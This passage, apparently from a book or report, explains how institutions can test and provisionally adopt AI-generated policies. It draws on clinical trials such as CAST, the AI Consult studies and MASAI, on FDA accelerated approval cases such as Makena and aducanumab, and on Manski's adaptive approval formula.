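In October 2023, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its AI model, AIFS, in parallel with its established model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. It published the AI forecasts as experimental and kept the physics model as its official system. In February 2025, after about 16 months, it made AIFS operational. It reported that AIFS was up to 20% better than the physics model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The centre still runs the physics model, which initially had a finer grid than AIFS.

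This kind of test works for weather models because a forecast doesn't change the weather, so researchers can check both models against the same storm. But when a treatment rule would have started a drug and the doctor didn't, nobody sees what the drug would have done. Running the rule silently for a month would cover about 8,300 of the hospital network's patients, but the board would still have to estimate the rule's effect on deaths by off-policy evaluation, with the same risk of confounding.

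Silent running stops the software from using readings taken after the decision, an error that can spoil tests on old records. The board would also learn how often the rule lacks the data it needs, how often it disagrees with doctors, and what senior doctors think of the disagreements. A benefits agency could do the same by having software score each new claim while officials decide under the old rule. The agency would learn which decisions would change, but not how people who were refused would have fared with the money.

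Silent running is also useful inside a trial. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a large language model reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left nearly as many problems unresolved as those who didn't. Penda thought the warnings were generally sound, so it began coaching clinicians to act on them. Live use also showed that the tool became slow when many clinicians used it at once, a fault that earlier testing had missed.

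### Staged rollout in random order

An institution that can't switch every site at once can draw lots for the order, a design statisticians call a stepped-wedge trial. Suppose a network of 20 hospitals switches four of them straight away and another four every three months. For the first year, some hospitals are on the new rule and others on the old one, so its board can compare their results in the same months.

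Mexico's government did something similar with Progresa, which paid poor rural families if their children attended school and family members went for health checks. In 1998 it began payments in 320 villages chosen at random from 506, and the other 186 joined about a year and a half later. Researchers compared the two groups and found that more children stayed in school in the villages that started early.

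Hospitals have to adopt the proposal in random order. Otherwise the most eager hospitals would go first, and their results might reflect their staff rather than the proposal. Comparing each hospital only with its own past isn't enough, since death rates also change with the seasons and with other improvements in care.

A staggered rollout is often the most practical way to test a public policy. Most reforms reach some offices before others anyway, and officials find it easier to defend delaying a reform for some offices than denying it to them. A transport agency could phase in a pipeline inspection rule by region if the law lets it treat operators differently for a while. It couldn't phase in a rule that has to start everywhere at once, such as one requiring a common radio signal for trains.

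The main drawback is that every site ends up adopting the proposal, so the board must be willing to stop the rollout if the early results are bad. Once the last site has switched, there is no comparison group left to reveal harms that develop slowly.

### Randomising people or sites

In an ordinary randomised trial, some people stay on the old practice until the end. Randomising individuals gives the most information per person, but only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another's. In an emergency department, a triage rule that moves one patient up the queue moves others down, so the whole department has to use the same rule at any one time. Doctors may also use what they have learned from the AI system's advice when they treat patients in the other group.

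Researchers therefore often randomise hospitals, clinicians or days. This requires more patients, because people treated in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. The number needed rises by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. Suppose the hospital network randomises wards of 1,000 patients each, and ρ is 0.001. The design effect is about 2, so the trial needs 113,600 patients instead of 56,800 and takes nearly 14 months instead of seven. Having each site use both rules in turn can recover much of the loss, because researchers can then compare a site with itself. The Utah and Idaho trial of vasopressin thresholds uses this design.

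A public service can run a randomised trial if it can vary what it does from place to place or day to day. EDITH, a trial of AI in UK breast screening, randomly assigns each clinic day to ordinary reading of the scans or to one of two ways of using AI. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Women take part unless they opt out.

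### CAST

A well-designed trial can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats had about four times the death rate of other survivors. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats very effectively, so doctors increasingly prescribed them to prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

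DeMets and Friedman give a full account in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Doctors first tried patients on one or more of three drugs, the third being moricizine. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could enter the main trial, which randomly assigned them either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. Treatment had therefore already succeeded in all of these patients by the measure doctors had been relying on.

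The trial's designers planned to enrol 4,400 patients and to use a one-sided test at the 5% level, since they did not aim to prove harm. The trial's independent monitoring board tightened the level to 2.5% and added a boundary for harm. In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. It knew the groups only as X and Y. The 22 deaths were about 5% of the total it expected, so it decided not to find out which group was on the drugs.

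By April 1989 the results had crossed the boundary for harm, and the board stopped the use of encainide and flecainide. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%).

Moricizine had looked slightly beneficial until then, so the researchers continued the trial with it alone. They also added a placebo group to the two-week period in which patients first tried the drug. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with three on placebo. The board ended that part of the trial in 1991.

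The extra beats predicted death, but suppressing them didn't prevent it, and the drugs probably caused other dangerous rhythms. An earlier trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, had suggested the danger. The cardiologist John Hampton, who tested it in about 1980, recalls in the James Lind Library that it reduced serious arrhythmias, but 9 of 48 patients on it died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a gap that large in that direction would arise in fewer than 1 in 100 trials. Hampton's team dismissed it because deaths weren't the outcome they had set out to study. Several journals rejected the paper, and it wasn't published until 1993.

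Doctors may since have made the opposite error. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they applied CAST's result to patients the trial had not studied, whose heart conditions were quite different.

An AI-generated policy can fail in the same way as these drugs if the institution judges it by whatever is quickest to measure. A triage rule that puts the quickest cases first can shorten the average wait while making the sickest patients wait longer. The board should choose an outcome that matters to patients and decide before the test begins which harms would stop the test.

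### AI Consult

The evidence on AI Consult shows a similar gap between what is easy to measure and what matters. In the 2025 study of 39,849 visits, doctors reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had it, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

These reviewers could judge a visit only by its notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to improve their notes. A clinician who adds a missing detail after a warning will look more careful, whether or not the patient gets better care. When Penda phoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

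*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians at 16 clinics. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

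Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, and the expert panel was more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians gave 23% lower odds of failure with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

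The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where more patients had the tool, the raw figures would blame the tool for a difference between clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

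| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined results because it was used mostly at the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

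The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it comes from a model fitted to only 196 failures. The tool looked beneficial at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this is weaker support than it sounds. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which is enough to matter when failures are so rare. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda did in 2025, would have made the groups easier to compare.

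### Not shown to work, or shown not to work

Agweyu and colleagues conclude in the trial's abstract that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. To show that a tool doesn't work, a trial has to rule out any benefit worth having. This trial's results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Later in the paper, they say that a large benefit is unlikely but a smaller one is possible.

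They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. By the formula used for the hospital's trial, with their own design effect of 1.5, a trial would need about 40,000 patients to detect a 23% reduction reliably. They estimated that a trial measuring hospitalisation and death, which are rarer, would need more than 100,000.

The same caution applies to claims that the tool is safe. There were 14 deaths or hospitalisations in the AI group and 17 in the other, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms, but the researchers warn that it doesn't establish equal safety. One of them, Bilal Mateen, called the results "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

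### Whether to adopt a four-cent tool

Running the model costs $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. The researchers' best estimate is that it would prevent about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, at a cost of about $8 per failure prevented. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they also found that spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the model cost.

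The adjusted result alone gives about a 94% chance that the tool prevents some failures. A sceptic who initially thought an effect of more than about 20% in either direction was unlikely would put the chance at about 78%. If causing a failure is as bad as preventing one is good, the tool is worth adopting whenever that chance is above 50%, so the sceptic should adopt it too.

That calculation leaves out harms the trial couldn't measure, such as rare but serious bad advice or clinicians losing skills because they rely on the tool. When experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings, they judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate in 4% of cases. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20%, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The tool might do more good if clinicians made better decisions about when to follow its advice. The four-cent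 figure also excludes the cost of building the tool into a records system and training staff.

Penda has good reason to keep using AI Consult because it already has the software, checks for harm, and can turn the tool off. The case is weaker for a health ministry that would have to equip and train rural clinics, whose patients and staff may differ from those in Nairobi. Mateen told NPR, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that he was working towards introducing the tool globally. A ministry that wants it could introduce it to clinics in random order and count treatment failures as it does so. Penda's 2025 study covered about 40,000 visits in 11 weeks, so a trial of the necessary size is feasible if someone pays to follow up the patients.

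A new trial would also need to use a current model, since the 2026 results are for a version of GPT-4o from May 2025.

### Proposals that only need to be no worse

Some proposals are meant to save money or labour, so they can be worth adopting even if outcomes don't improve. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new practice is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The new practice passes if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval stays within that margin.

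Sweden's MASAI trial used this test for AI in breast screening. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and it helped them find suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI passed narrowly, because the upper end of that interval was just below the limit of 1.20 set by the 20% margin. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, versus 73.8% without it, and was equally good at clearing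 healthy women. It reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial didn't establish that, because its results are also compatible with an 18% increase. What it did establish is that AI is unlikely to raise interval cancers by more than a fifth, while saving nearly half the reading work. That is a good reason to adopt it where radiologists are scarce.

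Whether a 20% margin is acceptable depends on how people value the labour saved, and someone has to decide that before the trial. At the Swedish rate, a 20% rise would mean about 740 more interval cancers a year in a programme the size of the UK's, which screens 2.1 million women a year.

AI Consult's adjusted result would also have met a 20% margin, since its upper limit was 1.08. But Agweyu and colleagues hadn't set a margin in advance, and people who choose one after seeing the results can choose one that the results meet. Meeting the margin would also have been less useful here because the tool didn't shorten the median consultation, which took 11 minutes with or without it.

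Careless trials can make non-inferiority easier to show. If staff ignore the new rule or use it on the wrong patients, the two groups become more alike, and a worse rule can pass. Small losses can also add up over repeated replacements, especially when an AI system proposes new rules often. If each rule may be up to 20% worse than the one before, the fourth replacement could be more than twice as bad as the original (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The institution can prevent this by comparing every new rule with the original.

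A stricter margin requires a much larger trial. Suppose the hospital's AI system proposed a cheaper treatment rule, and the board wanted to be sure the new rule raised the death rate by no more than 0.25 percentage points. If the two rules are equally good, the trial would need about 119,000 patients per arm, or more than two years of the network's patients in total. A margin of 0.5 points would need only about 30,000 per arm, but it would allow up to 500 extra deaths a year.

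EDITH combines both kinds of test. To succeed, AI must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than ordinary reading and recall no more than two extra women per 1,000 for further checks. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026) reported in November that the trial had begun in Cambridgeshire. The National Health Service will change its screening only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice.

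While the UK programme waits for EDITH's results, it may miss cancers that AI-assisted reading would find. One more cancer found per 1,000 women would mean about 2,100 a year across the programme, although some of those cancers would never have caused harm. The trial itself would find some of them, because two thirds of its participants will have AI-assisted reading. The reason to wait is that MASAI tested a single AI product in one country, whereas EDITH compares several in a programme that screens women only every three years. However, EDITH's first analysis will come before the researchers know the rate of interval cancers, so it will provide less evidence than MASAI did about the cancers that screening misses.

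### Why effects shrink at scale

A proposal that did well in a small trial often has a smaller effect when an institution adopts it widely. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos measured this for nudges, small changes in how an institution presents a choice, such as a reworded letter. They compared 26 trials from academic journals with 126 trials that two units ran for US government agencies. The share of people who did what the nudge encouraged rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the units' trials.

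DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, rather than to scale itself. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges. The median group that received a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and about 10,000 in the units' trials. A small trial can show a significant result only if the apparent effect is large, and journals tended to publish the significant results. An institution that picks the best-looking of many AI-generated rules will be disappointed for the same reason.

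A real effect can also shrink if an institution copies only part of what produced it. Korom and colleagues credit part of AI Consult's success to Penda coaching its clinicians and showing them how they ranked against their peers. A clinic that installs only the software may benefit less.

A board should therefore plan for a smaller benefit than the AI system predicts. If the hospital's new rule lowered the death rate only to 4.75%, the planned trial of 28,400 patients per arm would have about a 28% chance of detecting the improvement, and an 80% chance would require about 116,000 per arm. The smaller benefit would still save 250 lives a year, so the board shouldn't treat a trial that detects no benefit as proof that the rule is useless. The 1.4-point effect of the agencies' nudges was also worth having, since rewording a letter costs very little.

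### Effects too large to need a trial

Nobody ran a randomised trial before using insulin for type 1 diabetes or electric shocks to restart a heart in ventricular fibrillation. In *When Are Randomised Trials Unnecessary?* (2007), Paul Glasziou and colleagues explain why that was reasonable. These patients almost always died without treatment, and many recovered quickly once they received it. No other plausible difference between treated and untreated patients could explain so large a change. As a rough guide, Glasziou and colleagues suggest that bias alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in outcomes.

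The argument applies outside medicine too. If an online form rejects every application from one town, and an AI system's correction makes them all go through, the agency doesn't need to randomise towns to know that the correction works.

Few proposals have effects like that. Tiago Pereira, Ralph Horwitz and John Ioannidis searched tens of thousands of medical comparisons in 2012 and found that very large effects in first trials shrank about 90% of the time once they included later trials. They found a very large and well-supported reduction in deaths for only one treatment, a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood of newborns with failing lungs.

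The effect also has to be on the outcome that matters. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats quickly and almost completely, an effect doctors could see without a trial, but the drugs more than doubled the death rate. The hospital's rule is expected to reduce deaths by only a tenth, so it doesn't qualify for the exception.

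## Adopting a proposal provisionally

Since 1992 the FDA has used a form of provisional adoption for drugs, called accelerated approval. It has given patients some very good drugs years earlier, but companies have often been slow to finish the tests they promised.

### How accelerated approval works

The scheme covers drugs for serious diseases that seem to offer more than existing treatments. A company can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". Because surrogates can mislead, as extra heartbeats did in CAST, the company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients live longer or feel better. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company never finishes it.

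AIDS drugs are the best argument for the scheme. The FDA approved saquinavir in 1995 and indinavir in 1996 based on blood tests, and the US death rate from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997 as patients began taking combinations of these drugs. Many more people would have died if the agency had waited for trials that measured survival. By the end of 2024 the agency had granted 328 accelerated approvals based on surrogates, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint*.

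### The record in cancer

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. In 2018 FDA officials reviewed 25 years of them and reported that a majority had later shown a clinical benefit. Mezher (2018), in *Accelerated Approval in Oncology*, noted that companies had withdrawn 5% and had not finished the required trials for another 40%.

A later count by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, is less favourable. It covers 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2017, each with at least five years of follow-up.

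| Outcome | Share of the 46 uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 22% |
| Still waiting for a decision | 15% |
| Shown to improve survival or quality of life | 43% |

At least nine of the 46 therefore became regular approvals without evidence that patients lived longer or better. The FDA's figure is higher mainly because the agency also counted slower tumour growth as a benefit. However, a drug without a proven survival benefit may still have one. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which makes a real difference in survival harder to detect.

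The evidence on delays is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that the typical time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years over the decade to 2023. In *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025) found that it fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years between 1992 and 2024. A recently approved drug can count as converted only if its trial finished quickly, so such figures are easy to misread.

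A late confirmatory trial is a bad sign. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) reported on research linking delay to weaker drugs. It also described four cancer uses that companies withdrew after FDA approval. The first bad trial result came 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal took another 1 to 47 months.

Many patients take these drugs in the meantime. Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues' *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (2023), as reported by RAPS, found that more than a quarter of patients with any of five types of cancer received one of three such drugs instead of standard care between the drugs' approval and withdrawal. Some 178,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, got early access to cancer drugs from 2012 to 2020. According to ecancer's *Accelerated cancer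 drug approvals deliver limited survival gains at high cost* (2025), trials later showed that fewer than half of these drugs extended life.

A July 2026 study in JAMA found a different problem in 385 approvals of cancer drugs for adults from 2006 to 2025. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to a new use on the basis of a surrogate. The share based on tumour response rose from 10% to 42.6%, while the share based on survival fell from 40% to 18.7%. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes the researchers' worry that the FDA uses the provisional route too little. A regular approval is reasonable if earlier trials have shown that the surrogate predicts survival in that cancer. Otherwise, the company gets a permanent approval on provisional evidence and has no duty to complete that evidence. An institution could make the same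 mistake by creating a provisional route for AI-generated policies and then letting officials bypass it.

### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial in 463 women who had previously given birth early. Among women who took the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The timing of birth was a surrogate for the baby's health.

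The confirmatory trial had already begun in 2009, but its results didn't come out until March 2019. Because American doctors routinely prescribed the drug, few of their patients would risk getting a placebo, so the company recruited most of the 1,708 women in Russia and Ukraine. The drug made no clear difference. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and about 5% of babies in each group died or had serious complications.

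In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted only 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawing Makena. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a formal hearing, which didn't take place until October 2022. A second panel then voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023. Makena had been on the market for 12 years, including four after its failed trial.

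The company's defence had some merit, because women on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks far less often in the second trial than in the first. The second trial may therefore have missed a benefit for women at higher risk. But the company had no good evidence of that benefit, and early approval had made such evidence much harder to collect.

### Aducanumab

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows what can happen when experts don't accept the surrogate. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. When more data came in, one trial showed slightly slower decline at the high dose and the other showed no benefit. None of the FDA's outside advisers voted that the favourable trial was enough evidence that the drug worked.

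The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, on the grounds that it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three advisers resigned in protest, as Marks recounts. The agency gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. Medicare then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, so few patients took it. In January 2024 Biogen abandoned both the drug and the unfinished trial, so patients may never learn whether it works.

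The surrogate had some value. Lecanemab, a similar drug that also clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people, though the difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale. That result came more than a year after the FDA approved aducanumab. A hospital could similarly be left without a result if a vendor lost interest in its treatment rule halfway through the test. To prevent this, the hospital itself should hold the data and the money for the test.

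### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the scheme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and it must set the trial's conditions, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, by the day it approves the drug. Companies must report progress about every six months, and neglecting the trial is illegal. Congress also replaced the formal hearing, which had delayed Makena's withdrawal, with a shorter process in which the company can meet the commissioner and appeal in writing.

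Starting the confirmatory trial early is probably the most useful change, because it lets a company recruit patients before they can get the drug from their own doctors. However, the FDA can choose not to require it. The law also left the standard for surrogate endpoints unchanged, so the FDA could still approve a drug on evidence like aducanumab's. Few drugs approved since the reform have had time to fail a trial and face the faster withdrawal process.

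### Why the test goes unfinished

Doctors quickly start prescribing drugs with accelerated approval, and prices don't rise after conversion to regular approval, according to The ASCO Post's *Study shows increased prescribing after accelerated vs regular approval of cancer drugs*. The researchers concluded that companies therefore have "little incentive" to finish the required trials quickly. If the FDA converts an approval too soon, it "relinquishes significant leverage", Edward Cliff said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*.

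Patients also resist losing a treatment they believe in. In 2011 women with breast cancer pleaded with the FDA not to withdraw its approval of Avastin for their disease, and some believed the drug was keeping them alive. OICR's *Study puts spotlight on FDA’s accelerated approval of cancer drugs* describes ten drugs that remained on the market and in treatment recommendations after trials had failed to show they extended life. Some of those drugs had other approved uses, so their continued sale isn't always evidence of a mistake.

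Doctors don't always wait for the regulator before they cut back on a drug. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reported on drugs whose use fell soon after a bad trial result. But a doctor can stop prescribing a drug one patient at a time, whereas a nurse can't easily abandon a triage rule that the hospital has built into its software. Staff may also have forgotten how the old rule worked by the time results on the new one arrive.

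### Widening use as evidence arrives

Under accelerated approval, a drug goes from a few trial patients to unlimited sale in one day. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, proposes expanding its use gradually instead. He applies minimax regret, the method that put two thirds of the hospital's patients on the new rule, and repeats the calculation as results come in. If the old treatment has a known value of a, and the new one could be worth anything from L to U, the share of patients who should get the new one is

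(U − a) / (U − L).

In Manski's example, patients on the old treatment live an average of 3.5 of the next five years. At first nobody knows anything about the new drug, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years, and the share of patients given the new drug is 1.5 / 5, or 30%. Each year's deaths then narrow the range.

| Years of results | Possible average years lived on the new drug | Share who get it |
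|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

The share falls after the first year even though only 10% of patients on the new drug died, compared with 20% on the old one. The formula depends only on which averages are still possible, and the deaths on the new drug reduced its best possible average from 5 to 4.5. Most doctors would see the first year as good news and use the drug more. A board can avoid this odd result by starting from the range of plausible outcomes instead of all possible ones. If early results showed that the hospital's new rule could add at most 100 deaths a year but might still avert 500, the share would rise from two thirds to 500 / 600, or 83%.

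The FDA can't assign patients to treatments, so Manski suggests that it license companies to sell a limited quantity of a new treatment for a limited time. The company would run a longer trial that measured outcomes that matter to patients, and the agency would reset the limit as results arrived. A public health service or a hospital network could follow the formula more closely by choosing at random who gets the new treatment. Manski accepts that some people will object to treating similar patients differently, but points out that ordinary trials already treat them differently when nobody knows which treatment is better.

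The blog Healthcare Economist objects that longer trials would make drugs more expensive to develop, and that insurers might not pay until full approval. Manski leaves open how his proposal would affect the number of new drugs. The blog also argues that limiting the sale of a beneficial drug is hard to justify, and that nobody should sell a harmful one. This objection is weaker because it assumes the regulator already knows whether the drug is beneficial or harmful.

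*Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, by Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, takes the company's incentives into account. In their model, the best policy may be to limit early sales of a doubtful drug to some patients and promise a lower standard for final approval. The promise gives the company more reason to run the confirmatory trial. It also leads to the approval of some drugs that would fail the usual standard, so a regulator should make it only if companies would otherwise not run the trial.

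### Approval, withdrawal and liability

If an institution can withdraw a bad proposal later, or make its sponsor pay for the harm, it may need less evidence at the start. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) analyzes when these tools can replace one another.

In one model, a product is either good or bad, and evidence gradually changes the estimated probability that it is good. A planner who cared only about society would adopt the product if that probability became high enough and abandon it if the probability fell too low during testing. After adoption, the planner would withdraw it if the probability fell below a third threshold, lower than the one for adoption.

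That threshold is also below the break-even probability, because withdrawing the product ends the learning. The hospital's break-even probability is one third, so by this reasoning the board might keep using a rule for a while at a probability of 30%. The argument is weaker if the hospital can keep testing the rule on a small group after withdrawing it from everyone else.

A company in the model earns the same whether its product is good or bad. Without regulation, it would start selling at once and never stop. The best remedy depends on how much of the product's benefit goes to people other than the company:

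- If the company captures all the benefit, making it pay for all the harm is enough. Its interests then match society's, and it needs no approval from a regulator.
- If a moderate share goes to others, the regulator should set the ideal thresholds for approval and withdrawal, and use some liability to discourage companies from testing too many poor products.
- If most of it goes to others, as with a vaccine that also protects people who haven't had it, liability would make the company give up testing too early. The regulator should remove liability and set somewhat lenient thresholds for both approval and withdrawal.

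The model roughly fits practice. Most consumer goods need no approval, but their makers can be sued. Aircraft makers face both certification and lawsuits, while drug companies face long clinical trials but fewer lawsuits. The model fits drugs least well, because it predicts lenient approval and the actual trials are demanding. Henry and colleagues suggest that research subsidies may explain this, since they give companies another reason to keep testing.

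The model makes withdrawal look easier than it is. In the model, evidence keeps arriving after adoption at no direct cost, and the regulator can withdraw a product immediately. With Makena, the evidence took eight years to arrive and the withdrawal took another four. The power to withdraw a product can replace evidence before adoption only if somebody has paid for the later test and can act on the result.

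For changes that are expensive to reverse, such as closing a specialist unit, *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses when a regulator should commit in advance not to reopen the decision.

### Terms for an AI-generated policy

The estimate that the hospital could avert about 180 more deaths by using the new rule outside its two-year trial assumes that the hospital drops the rule as soon as it fails. If the chance of failure is 50%, each year's delay in dropping a failed rule would add 125 deaths in expectation, so a delay of about 17 months would cancel the whole gain. With a delay as long as Makena's, the expected added deaths would be almost three times the gain.

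The board should therefore agree on how the rule will end before anyone starts using it. Provisional adoption also has to be worth the risk. The engineer, who gives the rule an 80% chance, would favour adopting it provisionally, while the doctor, who gives it 10%, would be right to prefer a smaller trial.

A provisional adoption should be limited to a specified group of patients and an exact version of the rule, so that nobody extends it to another disease or updates the software without a new decision. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a similar approach for AI systems, in which a regulator can first restrict a system to a trial and then release or withdraw it. It is sensible to start with patients who do badly under the present rule. Craven (2026) reported in *Study* that people with breast cancer said weaker evidence was most acceptable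 when no other treatment existed.

The network also needs a comparison group from the first day. Following Manski's formula, it could choose a third of its wards at random to stay on the old rule. This uneven split needs about 12% more patients than an even one, or 63,900 in total. Randomising wards instead of patients roughly doubles that to 127,800, a number the network would treat in just over 15 months. Staff on the comparison wards would also stay practised in the old rule and could teach it to the others if the network had to go back.

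The adoption should expire on a fixed date. The hospital's would expire after 20 months, which includes three months to count later deaths and two for analysis. The old rule would then return unless the board voted to keep the new one. This puts the burden of proof on the new rule's supporters, whereas the FDA had to build a case against Makena while the drug stayed on sale. If the results are late, the board should let the adoption lapse unless there is a good reason for the delay. A government agency would have to write the expiry date into the regulation, because repealing a regulation usually takes a new round of rulemaking.

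Finally, the terms should specify the measure used to decide whether to end the adoption. For the hospital, it would be deaths from any cause within 90 days. The board would keep the rule only if the death rate on the new-rule wards were at least 0.1 percentage points lower, the cutoff that follows from its 50% prior. It could also end the adoption halfway through if the death rate were at least 0.1 percentage points higher, which would stop about 70% of failing rules early and fewer than 1% of working ones.

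If a vendor supplied the rule, the contract could give the vendor a financial reason to finish the test. Adoption is worth $1 million to the vendor, so the network might pay $200,000 of that at the start and the rest only if the rule passed. A hospital that built the rule itself has no vendor to hold to account, so it has to rely more on the expiry date and on someone outside the project to count the deaths.

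## Monitoring after adoption and going back

If the hospital's rule passes its test, the board will keep it, and doctors may follow it for years. A test that counted deaths within 90 days can't reveal a harm that takes two years to appear, or one so rare that no patient in the trial suffered it. The rule may also stop working after the test ends.

### What testing before adoption misses

Suppose 3,000 patients follow a new rule and none suffers a particular harm. If the true rate of the harm is r, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could therefore still be that high. In general, if none of n patients suffers the harm, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3 / n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

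In a network that treats 100,000 patients a year, a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 patients would affect 100 people a year. The hospital's own trial puts 28,400 patients on the new rule. Even if none of them suffered the harm, it could still affect about 11 patients a year across the network.

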